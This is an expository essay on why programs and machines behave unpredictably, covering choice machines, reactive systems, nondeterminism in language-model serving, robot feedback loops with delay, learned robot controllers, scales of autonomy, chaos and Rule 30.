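In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Alan Turing (1936) distinguished machines that run by themselves from machines that need outside decisions. Both kinds have a finite number of internal conditions and read and write symbols on a paper tape, one square at a time. The current condition and the symbol on the current square completely determine the next move of an "automatic machine", but only partly determine that of a "choice machine". When a choice machine reaches an ambiguous point, it stops until an external operator makes an arbitrary choice.

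Turing mentioned that choice machines could be useful for work with axiomatic systems, but he dealt only with automatic machines. The trading program that asks its user to break a tie is close to a choice machine. The sprinkler can also be treated as one, with the soil in place of the operator, because once a minute it reaches a point where it could continue in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* attributes the outside decision to a "device or operator", which could include a sensor. The comparison is a little loose, however, because Turing's operator chooses what the machine does next, whereas the soil only supplies a number and the programmer has already fixed the response to it.

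Programs that receive input throughout their run are now generally known as reactive systems, the term used in Harel and Pnueli's *On the Development of Reactive Systems* (1985). Pnueli (1990) explains that the role of such a system is to maintain an ongoing interaction with its environment rather than to produce a final result and stop. His examples include operating systems and the programs that control industrial plants. The prime printer is not a reactive system, because its job is finished once it has printed 541.

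A program that never finishes has no final answer to check, so Pnueli argues that engineers should specify and analyse it by its behaviours, the sequences of states or events it produces. For the sprinkler, one requirement might be that the valve never stays open for more than ten minutes at a time and, once shut, stays shut for at least an hour. If the program meets that requirement, the valve can be open for at most 210 minutes in any 24 hours, whichever of the 2¹⁴⁴⁰⁰ histories occurs. The programmer can therefore guarantee this limit without knowing any of the readings.

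The computer scientist Peter Wegner drew a much stronger conclusion from the difference between the two kinds of program. In *Models and Paradigms of Interaction* (1995), he extended Turing's machines with instructions for reading input as they run, and claimed that these "interaction machines" are more expressive than any computable function. He presented them as a counterexample to the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute any function that a person could compute by following a fixed procedure. *Why Interaction Is More Powerful Than Algorithms* (1997) adds that algorithms cannot express the behaviour of airline reservation systems. Wegner also gave the example of driving home from work, which no program could do by following a procedure that ignored the traffic.

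This is partly right. A program that only copies each sensor reading to its output can print a sequence that no Turing machine could print from a blank tape, and it almost certainly will if the readings come from an ideal beam splitter. But the program itself computes nothing, and the sequence is beyond a Turing machine because of the source of the readings.

The usual reply is that Wegner changed the problem. Prasse and Rittgen (1998), in *Why Church's thesis still holds*, observe that his definition of computability differs markedly from the classical one. The classical thesis is about functions, which take a complete input and give an output. If someone wrote all 1,440 of the sprinkler's readings on a tape at midnight, an ordinary Turing machine could compute every command the sprinkler gave that day. In the morning, the only obstacle was that the rest of the readings had not yet been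 taken.

Interaction can even be a handicap. A program with the whole day's readings could leave the valve shut at five o'clock because it rained at six, but the sprinkler has to decide before the rain. It also has to account for the effect of its own watering on the next reading, which recorded readings cannot show.

The University of Edinburgh's *Feedback on Wegner Paper*, written for students who had been asked to assess the argument, finds all of Wegner's arguments faulty in some respect, but also finds a good idea in the paper that he failed to bring out. That idea is plausibly that describing a program as a function from one input to one output omits the timing of the input, which is most of the difficulty for a sprinkler or a car. This is a good reason to study interaction separately, but it does not contradict the Church–Turing thesis.

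### Relying on the designer's knowledge

The sprinkler gets its readings from the soil, but the number 400 came from its designer, who knew or guessed how much water plants need. In their 2021 textbook on artificial intelligence, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of on its own percepts (what its sensors deliver to it) and learning. By this definition, which Schuster (2024) quotes in *Abstaining Machine Learning*, relying on the designer's number limits the sprinkler's autonomy.

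The definition requires learning as well as a sensor. The sprinkler has percepts, but it applies the same rule to every reading. Suppose a new version checks the soil an hour after each watering, then makes the next watering a minute longer if the reading is below 500 and a minute shorter if it is above 500. Two copies leave the factory set to ten minutes. After a month, the copy in a sandy garden might water for 17 minutes and the copy in a clay garden for six.

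The designer chose neither figure and may never know them. To predict what the new sprinkler will do, a person would need to know its past as well as the present state of the soil. The designer still supplied the target of 500 and the rule of changing the time by one minute, so by Russell and Norvig's definition the sprinkler is more autonomous than before but not fully autonomous. The original sprinkler already had what Johnson and Verdicchio call operational autonomy, which does not require learning.

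Schuster applies the definition to programs that can decline to answer. Her example is a classifier that uses measurements of a tumour to label it malignant or benign, but can also abstain. In one design, the classifier learns from labelled cases, and a separate, hand-written test discards any answer below a fixed level of certainty. In another, abstaining is one of the outputs available during training, and the classifier learns which features of the input should lead to it. Schuster concludes that the first design abstains less autonomously than it predicts, because its designers hard-coded the rule for abstaining. She claims only that the second design meets a minimal condition for autonomy, not that it is fully autonomous.

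In an experiment she describes, Thulasidasan and colleagues gave random labels to a tenth of their training images and put a smudge on each of those images. None of the images had the label "abstain", but the classifier learned to abstain when an image had a smudge, because training had penalized it more for guessing at random labels than for abstaining. The researchers had supplied the smudges and the penalty for abstaining, but they had not written a rule that connected them.

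Applying the definition to individual decisions has an advantage over asking whether a whole machine is autonomous, because a single program can rely on its designer for one decision and on its training for the next.

### Text as input

A software agent today is often a language model with tools, and most of its unspecified input is text. The user writes a prompt, a search tool returns web pages, and other tools return error messages or file contents. The agent's builders know that text will arrive and in what format, but not what it will be about, much as the sprinkler's designer knows that a number between 0 and 1,023 will arrive but not which one.

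A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, different texts of 1,000 tokens. That is more than the number of histories the moisture probe can produce in a day, and an agent may read many such texts in a few minutes. Like the sprinkler's one-line test, the network handles every possible input, computing scores for the next token even after texts that nobody has ever written. But nobody chose the model's response to a particular web page, whereas the sprinkler's programmer chose its response to dry soil.

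Text input, unlike weather, can be written by people who want to influence the program. For example, someone can write a web page that contains instructions for any agent that reads it. In 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned racial slurs from messages that Twitter users sent it.

Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI*, imagine two researchers who ask OpenAI's research agent, DeepResearch, to analyse how well climate policy works. One gets a report that emphasises econometric modelling because the agent found articles in economics journals. The other gets a report about social and political feasibility because the agent found policy journals. Mukherjee and Chang offer this as an example of the agent's randomness.

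The reports in the example seem to differ for two reasons. A random draw may have changed a word in the search query. The two searches then returned different articles, and given that different input, even a model with no randomness would probably have written different reports. To explain the difference, someone would need both the seed and a record of what the agent read.

### Other people's requests

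Some input is hidden from a program's user. Commercial services and open-source software that run language models often give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the highest-scoring token and the answer should be the same every time.

The explanation begins with rounding, this time inside the computer. Programs store most fractions as approximations with a limited number of digits, and round again after each addition. The order of the additions can therefore affect the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic,

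(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

The effect is easier to follow with a computer that keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which the computer rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 plus 8 is 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, has a more extreme case. They took four numbers of very different sizes and their negatives, which sum to exactly zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different results.

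A language model's scores come from very long sums. A common explanation for why the order of addition would change from one run to the next is that a graphics processor, or GPU, has many cores working at once and adds their results in whatever order they finish. *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* relies on this explanation, and adds that the network then amplifies the tiny differences.

Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab dispute the idea that running GPU cores in parallel makes a language model's results unpredictable. They multiplied the same two large matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got exactly the same result each time, although the cores were working in parallel. Some GPU operations do add numbers in the order they arrive, but a language model typically uses none of these operations when it scores its next token.

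They trace the variation to the way a server groups requests. To save time, the server processes several users' requests in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The small programs that run on the GPU, called kernels, divide the work differently for different batch sizes. Suppose each request requires a sum of 100 numbers. If there are 500 requests, each core can add up whole sums by itself. If there is only one request, it is faster for five cores to add 20 numbers each and then combine the subtotals. This changes the order of the additions, so the last digits may differ.

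A server of this kind can be deterministic, since the same complete set of requests would give the same answers. But each user knows only their own request. The other requests are also input to the program and, as far as the user can tell, they vary at random. They affect the user's answer only through rounding, so none of their text leaks into it.

A difference in the last digits changes the answer only when two tokens are almost tied for the highest score. Once one token differs, the rest of the texts can diverge, as they do after different random draws.

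To measure the effect, He and colleagues sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the language model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero, and had it generate 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

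Both continuations are true, since Queens is part of New York City. The first split accounts for very little of the variation. The 992 texts that still agreed after it must have split many more times in the remaining 900 or so tokens, because the most common text appeared only 78 times. The experiment used one prompt and one model, so it can't establish how often answers vary in general, but it does show that a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers.

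He and colleagues then replaced the kernels with "batch-invariant" ones, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, an ordinary kernel might divide 1,000 items evenly among four cores one time and a different number of cores the next. The new kernel always cuts them into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

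The remedy slows the model down. In a separate test with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. An improved version took 42 seconds, about 60 per cent longer than the ordinary software. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, later reduced the overhead to about 34 per cent.

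Engineers have since looked for faster methods. *LLM-42* (2026) argues that batch-invariant kernels slow down every request, even if only one user needs a repeatable answer. It instead generates tokens in the ordinary way, checks them with a repeatable computation, and goes back whenever the two disagree. Only requests that need a repeatable answer have to go through the check. *CoRun* (2026) uses the fact that most ordinary kernels give a request the same result at any position in a batch, as long as the batch has the same shape. The server can therefore pad its batches to a standard shape and keep most of its fast kernels.

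Besides other users' requests, the server's memory is a hidden input. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studied its effect by sending requests one at a time, so that no batch could vary. A server often stores its work on the opening of a prompt and reuses it when the same opening comes up again. It then has fewer tokens to process in one pass, which can also change the order of the additions. *Vosti* (2026) therefore argues that the software that schedules requests and manages the stored work must be repeatable, as well as the kernels.

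*The Token Not Taken* (2026) separates two requirements for a repeatable answer at temperatures above zero: a fixed seed for the random draws and a serving system that repeats the arithmetic exactly. An agent that searches the web would also need to find the same pages, which may have changed since the last run.

*Indeterminism in Large Language Models* suggests that unrepeatable behaviour might be a basis for genuine novelty and could help people judge when an artificial system has "lifelike autonomy". The Feynman experiment counts against this. The model, prompt and temperature stayed the same, and the variation disappeared when He and colleagues changed the order in which the GPU added numbers. It would be odd to say that this change took away the model's autonomy. The paper also proposes that designers could build unrepeatability into their systems, but a beam splitter attached to the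 trading program already does that, and it doesn't make the program any better at choosing shares.

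## Actuators: programs that move things

When the sprinkler opens its valve, the soil gets wetter and the moisture probe's next reading goes up. This is a feedback loop, in which a machine's actions change its later sensor readings. A weather station has no such loop, because it doesn't affect the rain it measures.

A machine with a feedback loop repeats three steps. It reads its sensors, computes a command from the readings and its internal state, and sends the command to its actuators. The surroundings then change, partly because of the command, and the cycle starts again. The function *f* in the first section described only the program. A loop needs a second function for the physical world:

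(next condition of the world, next input) = *g*(current condition of the world, output)

The programmer writes *f*, but *g* depends on friction, weight, wiring and everything else that comes between a command and the next reading.

This makes robots harder to test. Engineers can test a spam filter on last year's email because its answers don't change the emails in the file, but they can't test a steering program that way on last year's camera recordings. If the program turns the wheel further than the original driver did, the next image should show the road from a different angle, and the recording doesn't contain that image. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a large test of robots in real buildings, cites this dependence of each step on the last as one reason robots are hard to evaluate reliably.

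### A robot and a wall

Suppose a robot should drive along a wall at a distance of 50 cm. At each step its program measures the distance, subtracts 50 to get the error, and shifts the robot by 1.5 times the error in the opposite direction. If the robot starts 58 cm from the wall, the error is 8. It moves 12 cm towards the wall, which makes the error −4, so it is now 4 cm too close. The next correction is 6 cm away from the wall. The errors are

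8, −4, 2, −1, 0.5

Each error is half the size of the last and in the opposite direction, so the robot soon settles at 50 cm.

Now suppose that each measurement arrives one step late, perhaps because the sensor takes time to process an echo. The code is the same. It still multiplies the number it receives by 1.5, but that number describes where the robot was one step earlier:

new error = current error − 1.5 × previous error

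If the robot was standing still at 58 cm before it started, the first late measurement is also 8, and the first move again leaves an error of −4. The second measurement is still 8, although the robot is already too close to the wall, so it moves another 12 cm towards it. The errors are

8, −4, −16, −10, 14, 29, 8, −35.5, −47.5

After eight moves the robot is 2.5 cm from the wall, and the thirteenth would take it through the plaster.

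Whether the robot settles depends on the size of the correction as well as the delay. Suppose each correction is the measured error multiplied by *k*. With prompt measurements, each step multiplies the error by 1 − *k*, so the robot settles for any *k* between 0 and 2. With measurements one step late, it settles only if *k* is between 0 and 1. When *k* is exactly 1, a robot with prompt measurements corrects its whole error in one move, but with late measurements the error goes through 8, 0, −8, −8, 0, 8 and repeats that cycle forever. A designer who knows about the delay can choose 0.5, which gives errors of 8, 4, 0, −2, −2, −1, 0 that continue to shrink toward zero.

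Predicting whether this robot will settle or crash requires knowing the sensor's delay, which isn't in the source code. Someone who has the code and knows the delay can calculate every position. The program contains no random numbers, and the robot isn't a chaotic system, in which a tiny difference at the start grows until it dominates the outcome. Starting with an error of 8.08 instead of 8 would make every later error 1 per cent larger and change nothing else.

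Sifakis describes a machine's surroundings as a set of possible situations connected by two kinds of change: those the machine can trigger, and those that happen whatever it does. A sound plan must avoid the bad situations and reach the target whichever of the uncontrolled changes occur. A driverless car faces far too many possible situations to work out such a plan in full, so its program plans a short way ahead while driving. Sifakis says this may be enough for a simple safety goal such as avoiding harmful situations.

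### Loops that look purposeful

Very simple loops can produce behaviour that onlookers describe in terms of wants and fears. In 1948 and 1949 William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, built two small three-wheeled robots that he called tortoises. Each had a light sensor, a switch that closed when something pushed its shell, one motor for driving and another for steering. Two vacuum tubes controlled each robot in place of a program.

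In the dark, the steering motor kept turning the front wheel and the light sensor together, so the tortoise wandered in loops. When the sensor faced a moderately bright light, the steering motor stopped and the tortoise drove towards the light. Very bright light started the steering again, so the tortoise approached a lamp, veered away before reaching it, and came back.

As the battery's voltage fell, the circuit became less sensitive to light. A lamp that had been bright enough to turn the tortoise away now attracted it, as a moderate light would, and the tortoise drove right up to it. Walter put a bright lamp in the hutch that held the charger, so the tortoise drove in when its battery was low. No part of the circuit represented hunger or the hutch, though a visitor might have said that the tortoise got hungry and went home to eat.

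Walter also fitted a small lamp to the front of the tortoise, which was on while the steering motor ran. When the tortoise faced a mirror, its sensor detected the lamp's reflection and the steering stopped, which turned the lamp off. The steering then started again and the lamp came back on. The tortoise flickered and jigged in front of the mirror, and Walter remarked that the same behaviour in an animal might be taken as evidence of some self-awareness.

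The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg simplified the idea further in *Vehicles* (1984), a book of thought experiments. One vehicle has two light sensors at the front and two driven wheels at the back, and each sensor controls the speed of one wheel. Suppose a lamp ahead and to the right gives a reading of 6 on the right sensor and 4 on the left. If each sensor drives the wheel on its own side, the right wheel turns faster and the vehicle swings left, away from the lamp. If the wires cross, the left wheel turns faster and the vehicle swings towards the lamp, speeding up as the readings rise, until it hits the lamp.

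Braitenberg called the first vehicle a coward and the second aggressive. In a third version, light slows the wheels. If each wheel's speed is 10 minus the reading on its own side, the left wheel turns at 6 and the right at 4, so the vehicle turns towards the lamp. It slows down as it approaches and stops nearby, which Braitenberg described as love. He concluded that inventing such a machine is much easier than working out its wiring by watching it. People who see only the movements tend to assume the mechanism is more complicated than two wires.

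Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, used the same approach for machines that had to work in offices. In a 1986 paper, he described a controller with several layers that run at once, each with its own connection from sensors to motors. Many other mobile robots of the time built a model of the room and planned a route through it before moving. The lowest layer of Brooks's controller moves the robot away from anything that comes near. The next makes it wander by choosing a new random heading every ten seconds or so, and a third picks out distant places and steers the robot toward them. A higher layer can override signals in a lower one, but the lower one keeps running. If a person steps in front of the robot, the lowest layer can steer it aside without a new plan.

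Brooks co-founded iRobot, which began selling the Roomba in 2002. Early models had no map. They switched between a few behaviours, such as spiralling outwards from one spot, following a wall, and crossing the floor until they bumped into something and then turning by a partly random angle. Sensors underneath detected the edge of a staircase and made the robot back away. Many later models build a map and clean in rows.

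Johnson and Verdicchio attribute the Roomba's unpredictability to its input and to the average owner's ignorance of its internal computations. Early models were also unpredictable because they made random turns. The owner can't predict the robot's path but can expect a fairly clean floor. If the robot's passes fell entirely at random, it would miss about 37 per cent of the floor after sweeping an area equal to the whole room, because it would sweep some places more than once. After sweeping four times that area, it would miss about 2 per cent. Real passes are less evenly spread because they rarely run along the skirting board, so the robot needs a separate behaviour for following walls.

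### Learning by adding noise

The Roomba's designers chose its behaviours, but a robot can also use random numbers to find movements that nobody has written down. Johnson and Verdicchio give the example of a Google experiment in which robot arms learned to open doors. In their account, the robots started from rough commands, added a small random value to them on each attempt, and stored the movements that worked best. The paper they cite is about grasping objects. Google's door experiments appear in a blog post by Levine, Lillicrap and Kalakrishnan (2016), *How Robots Can Acquire New Skills from Their Shared Experience*, and Gu, Holly and colleagues (2016) describe one of them in more detail in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation with Asynchronous Off-Policy Updates*.

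In the experiment by Gu and colleagues, nobody supplied rough commands or demonstrations. A neural network received 21 numbers, including the angles and speeds of the arm's joints, the position of its hook and the orientation of the door. Twenty times a second it computed a command for the joints, and the program added noise:

command = network's output + random number

Without the noise, learning could stall. If the network's commands always left the hook 3 cm short of the handle, every attempt would look much the same, and the network could not learn from the records that reaching further is better. With noise, some attempts would fall 5 cm short and others would touch the handle. Successive random numbers were similar, so the arm drifted one way for a while instead of trembling on the spot.

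The researchers designed a score that rose as the hook approached the handle and as the door opened. Two robots sent records of their attempts, good and bad, to a central computer, which adjusted the network to predict which commands would lead to high scores. Each robot copied the latest network at the start of its next attempt. The system therefore used its failures as well as its successes, whereas Johnson and Verdicchio's summary suggests that it simply stored its best movements.

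At first the robots could not reach the handle. Later they occasionally touched it or pulled it by accident, and with more training they reached it consistently. After about two and a half hours they opened the door in 20 out of 20 trials, whereas a robot training alone needed more than four hours. A robot with a true success rate of 86 per cent would succeed 20 times in a row about one time in twenty, so the result doesn't prove that the robots would never fail. The door also stayed in the same place throughout. In another experiment in the blog post, people first guided the arms by hand, which is closer to Johnson and Verdicchio's description. Each robot practised on a different door, and the resulting controller also opened one with a handle that none of them had encountered.

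Gu and colleagues limited the effect of the noise by setting a maximum speed and a range of positions for each joint and keeping the hook inside an imaginary sphere. If a command would have moved the hook outside the sphere, the program changed the command. They used the noise only during training. Without it, the finished network is deterministic, although random numbers helped determine which network the training produced.

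*Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016), which Johnson and Verdicchio cite, has a better measurement of what feedback contributes. Over two months, between 6 and 14 robot arms made more than 800,000 attempts to pick things out of bins. About half of the attempts used random movements, which succeeded 10 to 30 per cent of the time. A network learned from the results to estimate, from a camera image, the chance that a given movement would end in a successful grasp.

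The program draws 64 random candidate movements, keeps the six with the best estimates from the network, and draws new candidates similar to those. After three rounds, it carries out the best movement and takes a new image. It repeats this process two to five times a second. If the estimate for closing the gripper immediately is at least 90 per cent of the estimate for the best movement, the program closes the gripper.

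In 100 attempts to grasp unfamiliar objects, this controller failed 20 per cent of the time. A version that looked only once, chose a place to grasp and moved there failed 43 per cent of the time, although it had the same kind of network and the same training data. It could not respond when an object rolled or the arm missed its target. The continuous controller could correct such errors, even though the arms had worn unevenly and their cameras pointed in slightly different directions.

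The controller also gripped soft objects in a way that nobody had programmed. It put a finger on either side of a hard object, but with a sponge it put one finger into the middle and the other to the side. The researchers called such strategies unconventional.

### Robots that follow instructions

The robots of 2016 learned one skill at a time. Many current robots use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces motor commands. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent model from the company Physical Intelligence. It has about five billion parameters, most of them from an existing model trained on images and text. A smaller part, with 860 million parameters, produces the motor commands.

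The input is recent images from several cameras, the positions of the robot's joints, and a prompt. For a long task such as "clean the kitchen", a second model breaks the work into steps such as "open the fridge door". A third can generate a picture of how the scene should look shortly after, showing details the words leave out, such as where the hand should hold the handle. The main model then computes a short series of movements. The robot often carries out only the first part of the series before the model computes a new one from new images. This is still a cycle of sensing, computing and acting, and the time a large network takes to compute causes the same kind of delay as in the wall-following robot.

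The training data include clumsy and failed attempts, labelled with their speed, any mistakes, and a quality score from 1 to 5. When the robot is working, the prompt specifies high quality and no mistakes. Ai and colleagues report that the model follows instructions in kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data. They also report that it folded a T-shirt with a type of robot that had never trained on laundry, about as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts with that robot. It could also do a new task, loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, when a person talked it through the steps. After they used this coaching to train the model that issues instructions, the robot could do the task alone.

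These are a developer's claims about its own product. Nguyen and colleagues tested five specialised vision-language-action models, including an earlier one from Physical Intelligence, and three general-purpose AI models at 124 sites such as offices, homes, food courts and factories. In each of 5,699 comparisons during September and October 2026, two models attempted the same task in the same place without special training for it. The general-purpose models did about as well as the specialised ones, but no model of either kind could complete the tasks reliably. In a separate test, each specialised model first trained on 100 demonstrations of every task, but none completed any of the five tasks set for a humanoid robot. Their average progress on those tasks ranged from 13 to 23 per cent.

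Some reported figures are much higher, but they depend on what was unfamiliar to the robot and how the researchers scored it. In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), a robot succeeded in 92.5 per cent of trials on short, familiar tasks. It scored 82.5 per cent on long tasks that differed from its training, including some in which every object was replaced by an unfamiliar kind. But on the long tasks, the robot received partial credit for each step it completed. Under this scoring, a robot that completes a three-step task in five trials out of ten and misses one step in each of the others scores 83 per cent, although it finished the task only half the time.

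Success rates are lower when more than the objects is new. In buildings it had not encountered in training, the model in *Qwen-VLA* (2026) reached its destination 57.5 per cent of the time on one set of instructions and 59.6 per cent on another. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports an average of 57.4 per cent on a set of simulated household tasks, some of which combine skills in ways absent from the training. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) found that π0.5, the earlier Physical Intelligence model, succeeded 24 per cent of the time on entirely new tasks. The names of the paper's tasks match those of RLBench, a simulated test, so the figure probably doesn't come from physical robots. These tests used different robots and rules, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. They do suggest that a robot's performance in a familiar kitchen is a poor guide to how it will perform on a new task.

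The hardware can matter as much as the task. In a simulated test, *RoboLab* (2026) found that learned controllers were highly sensitive to a small shift of the camera on the robot's wrist. Knocking the camera's bracket can therefore change what a robot does, though the knock, like the late measurement, appears nowhere in the program.

### How people grade autonomy

Engineers often want to describe how autonomous a machine is as well as whether it is autonomous. ISO 8373, the robotics vocabulary cited in the first section, defines a robot as a programmed mechanism that moves and has "a degree of autonomy". A factory arm and a robot that explores caves both meet this definition, but the standard has no scale for comparing how autonomous they are.

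SAE J3016, the car industry's vocabulary for driving automation, defines levels based on which parts of driving the system does, who takes over when something goes wrong, and where the system can operate.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over after a failure | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | – |
| 1 | Driver and system share them | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
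| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | System | System | Driver, when asked | Limited conditions |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a person could drive |

Levels 4 and 5 differ only in the last column. A taxi that can work only in certain cities is at Level 4, even if nobody sits at the wheel, although a popular summary of the scale that Sifakis reproduces gives a robotic taxi as an example of Level 5. A slow shuttle that circles a single car park without human help is also at Level 4. The level doesn't measure how difficult the driving is or how well the system does it.

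In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), K. J. Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang proposed a scale for software agents with five levels, each named after the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. An approver is needed only for certain decisions, such as risky ones. An observer can only watch the agent and stop it. Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design decision, separate from the agent's capabilities and the setting in which it operates. The same language model could write an email for a user to edit or send a thousand emails overnight, depending on the software around it.

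Such scales are most often based on how much a human is involved. In *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, Pittman (2024) traces the ten-level scales to one that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. He also describes the ALFUS framework, whose developers argued that a machine's autonomy can't be separated from its mission and the complexity of its environment. He reports that other researchers object to levels altogether and consider them meaningless at best and dangerous at worst. One reason for doubt is that a single number has to cover several functions. A car may steer itself but still need a person to choose the destination, refuel it and notice a strange smell.

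Pittman proposes to determine a machine's level of autonomy by watching it, without access to its design. His method compares the machine's sequence of actions with a table of human behaviour and converts the difference into a level. He has not tested it on real machines. A basic difficulty is that a machine's movements alone don't reveal how much a person contributed, since a car with a remote driver may take a corner in the same way as a car without one.

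None of these scales measures unpredictability. One formula in Pittman's survey, which he attributes to Meakin, takes the number of changes in a machine's environment, subtracts the number of times a supervisor intervened, and divides the result by the number of changes. A delivery robot that needs help 10 times in 200 changes scores 0.95. A thermostat that handles 200 changes without help scores 1, the maximum, although anyone who knows the temperature can predict what it will do next.

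A high grade of autonomy can require predictability. A passenger has little reason to feel safe sleeping in a Level 4 car unless its makers have good evidence of how it will behave when a sensor fails, because nobody will take over. At Level 2 the makers can rely on the driver to deal with surprises. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the owner of an agent that renames a folder of photographs by date every night may be only an observer, but knows what the file names will be. A writer who asks a language model for one sentence at a time is an operator, at the lowest level of the scale, and often can't guess the next word.

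## Why full knowledge of the code may not yield a prediction

Someone who has a program's complete code may still be unable to predict what it will do. Often they lack other information, such as the seed, a future sensor reading or the length of a hardware delay. Prediction can also fail because a tiny error in the starting value grows until the prediction is useless (sensitivity), because finding the result takes as much work as running the program (computational work), or because no general method exists for answering the question (undecidability). Either of the first two obstacles can occur without the other.

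### Errors that double

The logistic map is a rule that turns one number between 0 and 1 into another:

*x*′ = 4*x*(1 − *x*)

If the starting value is 0.2, the next values are 0.64, 0.9216 and about 0.2890. Suppose an observer knows the rule but measures the starting value as 0.2000001.

| Step | From 0.2 | From 0.2000001 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2000000 | 0.2000001 | 0.0000001 |
| 5 | 0.585421 | 0.585417 | 0.000004 |
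| 10 | 0.147837 | 0.147927 | 0.00009 |
| 15 | 0.003936 | 0.004466 | 0.0005 |
| 20 | 0.820 | 0.710 | 0.11 |
| 23 | 0.126 | 0.975 | 0.85 |

On average the gap doubles at each step, and 23 doublings turn 0.0000001 into about 0.84. A single step can multiply a small gap by nearly 4 when *x* is close to 0 or 1, or shrink it when *x* is close to a half. The gap stops growing once it is of order one, because both values stay between 0 and 1, and by then the observer's prediction is no better than a guess.

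Measuring the starting value more precisely extends the prediction only slightly, by about 3.3 steps for each extra decimal place. Predicting the hundredth value to one decimal place therefore requires a starting value correct to about 31 places. The sprinkler's converter, which has 1,024 levels, would allow prediction about ten steps ahead, and a converter with a million levels would allow about twenty.

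The cost of the calculation is not the problem, because this rule has a shortcut. After *n* steps the value is

sin²(2ⁿ × arcsin √*x*₀)

where *x*₀ is the starting value. Anyone can use this to go straight to step 1,000. But the formula multiplies any error in the start by 2ⁿ, so it needs just as many correct digits as the step-by-step calculation.

Rounding inside the computer has the same effect as a measurement error. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits. If one program computes 4*x*(1 − *x*) and another computes the algebraically equal 4*x* − 4*x*², they usually give unrelated values after fifty-odd steps, even if both start from 0.2. Each program is deterministic and repeats its own sequence exactly, but to predict that sequence an observer needs the program's actual code, not only the equation.

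Mathematicians call such behaviour chaotic. Calude and Longo trace the study of chaos to Henri Poincaré's 1892 work on three bodies that attract one another, such as a sun and two planets. He found that a disturbance too small for any instrument to detect could grow into a measurable difference in the bodies' paths. Turing later wrote that moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might determine whether an avalanche killed a man a year later. Many machines, including the wall-following robot in the previous section, don't amplify errors like this.

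### Rule 30 and the cost of finding out

A program can also be hard to predict even when its starting state is known exactly. One example is Rule 30, which the physicist Stephen Wolfram first noticed in the early 1980s. It acts on a row of black and white cells. At each step, every cell's new colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. If the left neighbour is white, the cell becomes black when it or its right neighbour is black. If the left neighbour is black, the cell becomes black only when it and its right neighbour are both white.

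With 1 for black, a single black cell produces these rows:

```
        1
       111
      11001
     1101111
    110010001
```

In Rule 30, the column under the first cell begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, where 1 is a black cell. The rule uses no random seed, outside input or rounding, so anyone who knows it and the starting row can compute the column exactly. Yet the column looks like coin tosses. Wolfram (2019) reports in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* that it doesn't start to repeat in its first billion cells, of which 500,025,038 are black. A billion tosses of a fair coin would typically miss an even split by a similar amount.

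The obvious way to find the *n*th cell in this column is to compute all the rows above it, which takes about *n*² updates, or a trillion for the millionth cell. Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for determining whether the column ever becomes periodic, whether black and white cells occur equally often in the long run, and whether finding the *n*th cell always takes work at least proportional to *n*.

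Rule 90 looks just as simple but has a shortcut. Under this rule, a cell becomes black when exactly one of its neighbours is black. Starting from a single black cell, take the cell *k* places to the right after *n* steps, where *n* and *k* are both even or both odd. It is black exactly when every 1 in the binary form of (*n* + *k*)/2 has a 1 in the same place in the binary form of *n*. For example, after 5 steps the cell 3 places to the right is black, because 4 is 100 and 5 is 101. Finding a cell's colour after a million steps only requires comparing two numbers of at most 20 binary digits. Someone comparing the two rules would have little reason to guess that Rule 90 has such a shortcut and the other rule has none that anyone knows of.

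Wolfram introduced the idea of computational irreducibility, which applies to processes whose outcome cannot be found appreciably faster than by running them. According to *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013), he conjectured that most processes of the kind he studied are irreducible, but the idea still lacked a robust formal definition. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) seeks a definition based on speed, under which no method can reach the *n*th state sooner than the process itself. It adds that irreducibility depends on the model of computation as well as the process. For example, a computer with one processor per cell could produce *n* rows of the cellular automaton Rule 30 in *n* steps, while a single processor needs about *n*² updates.

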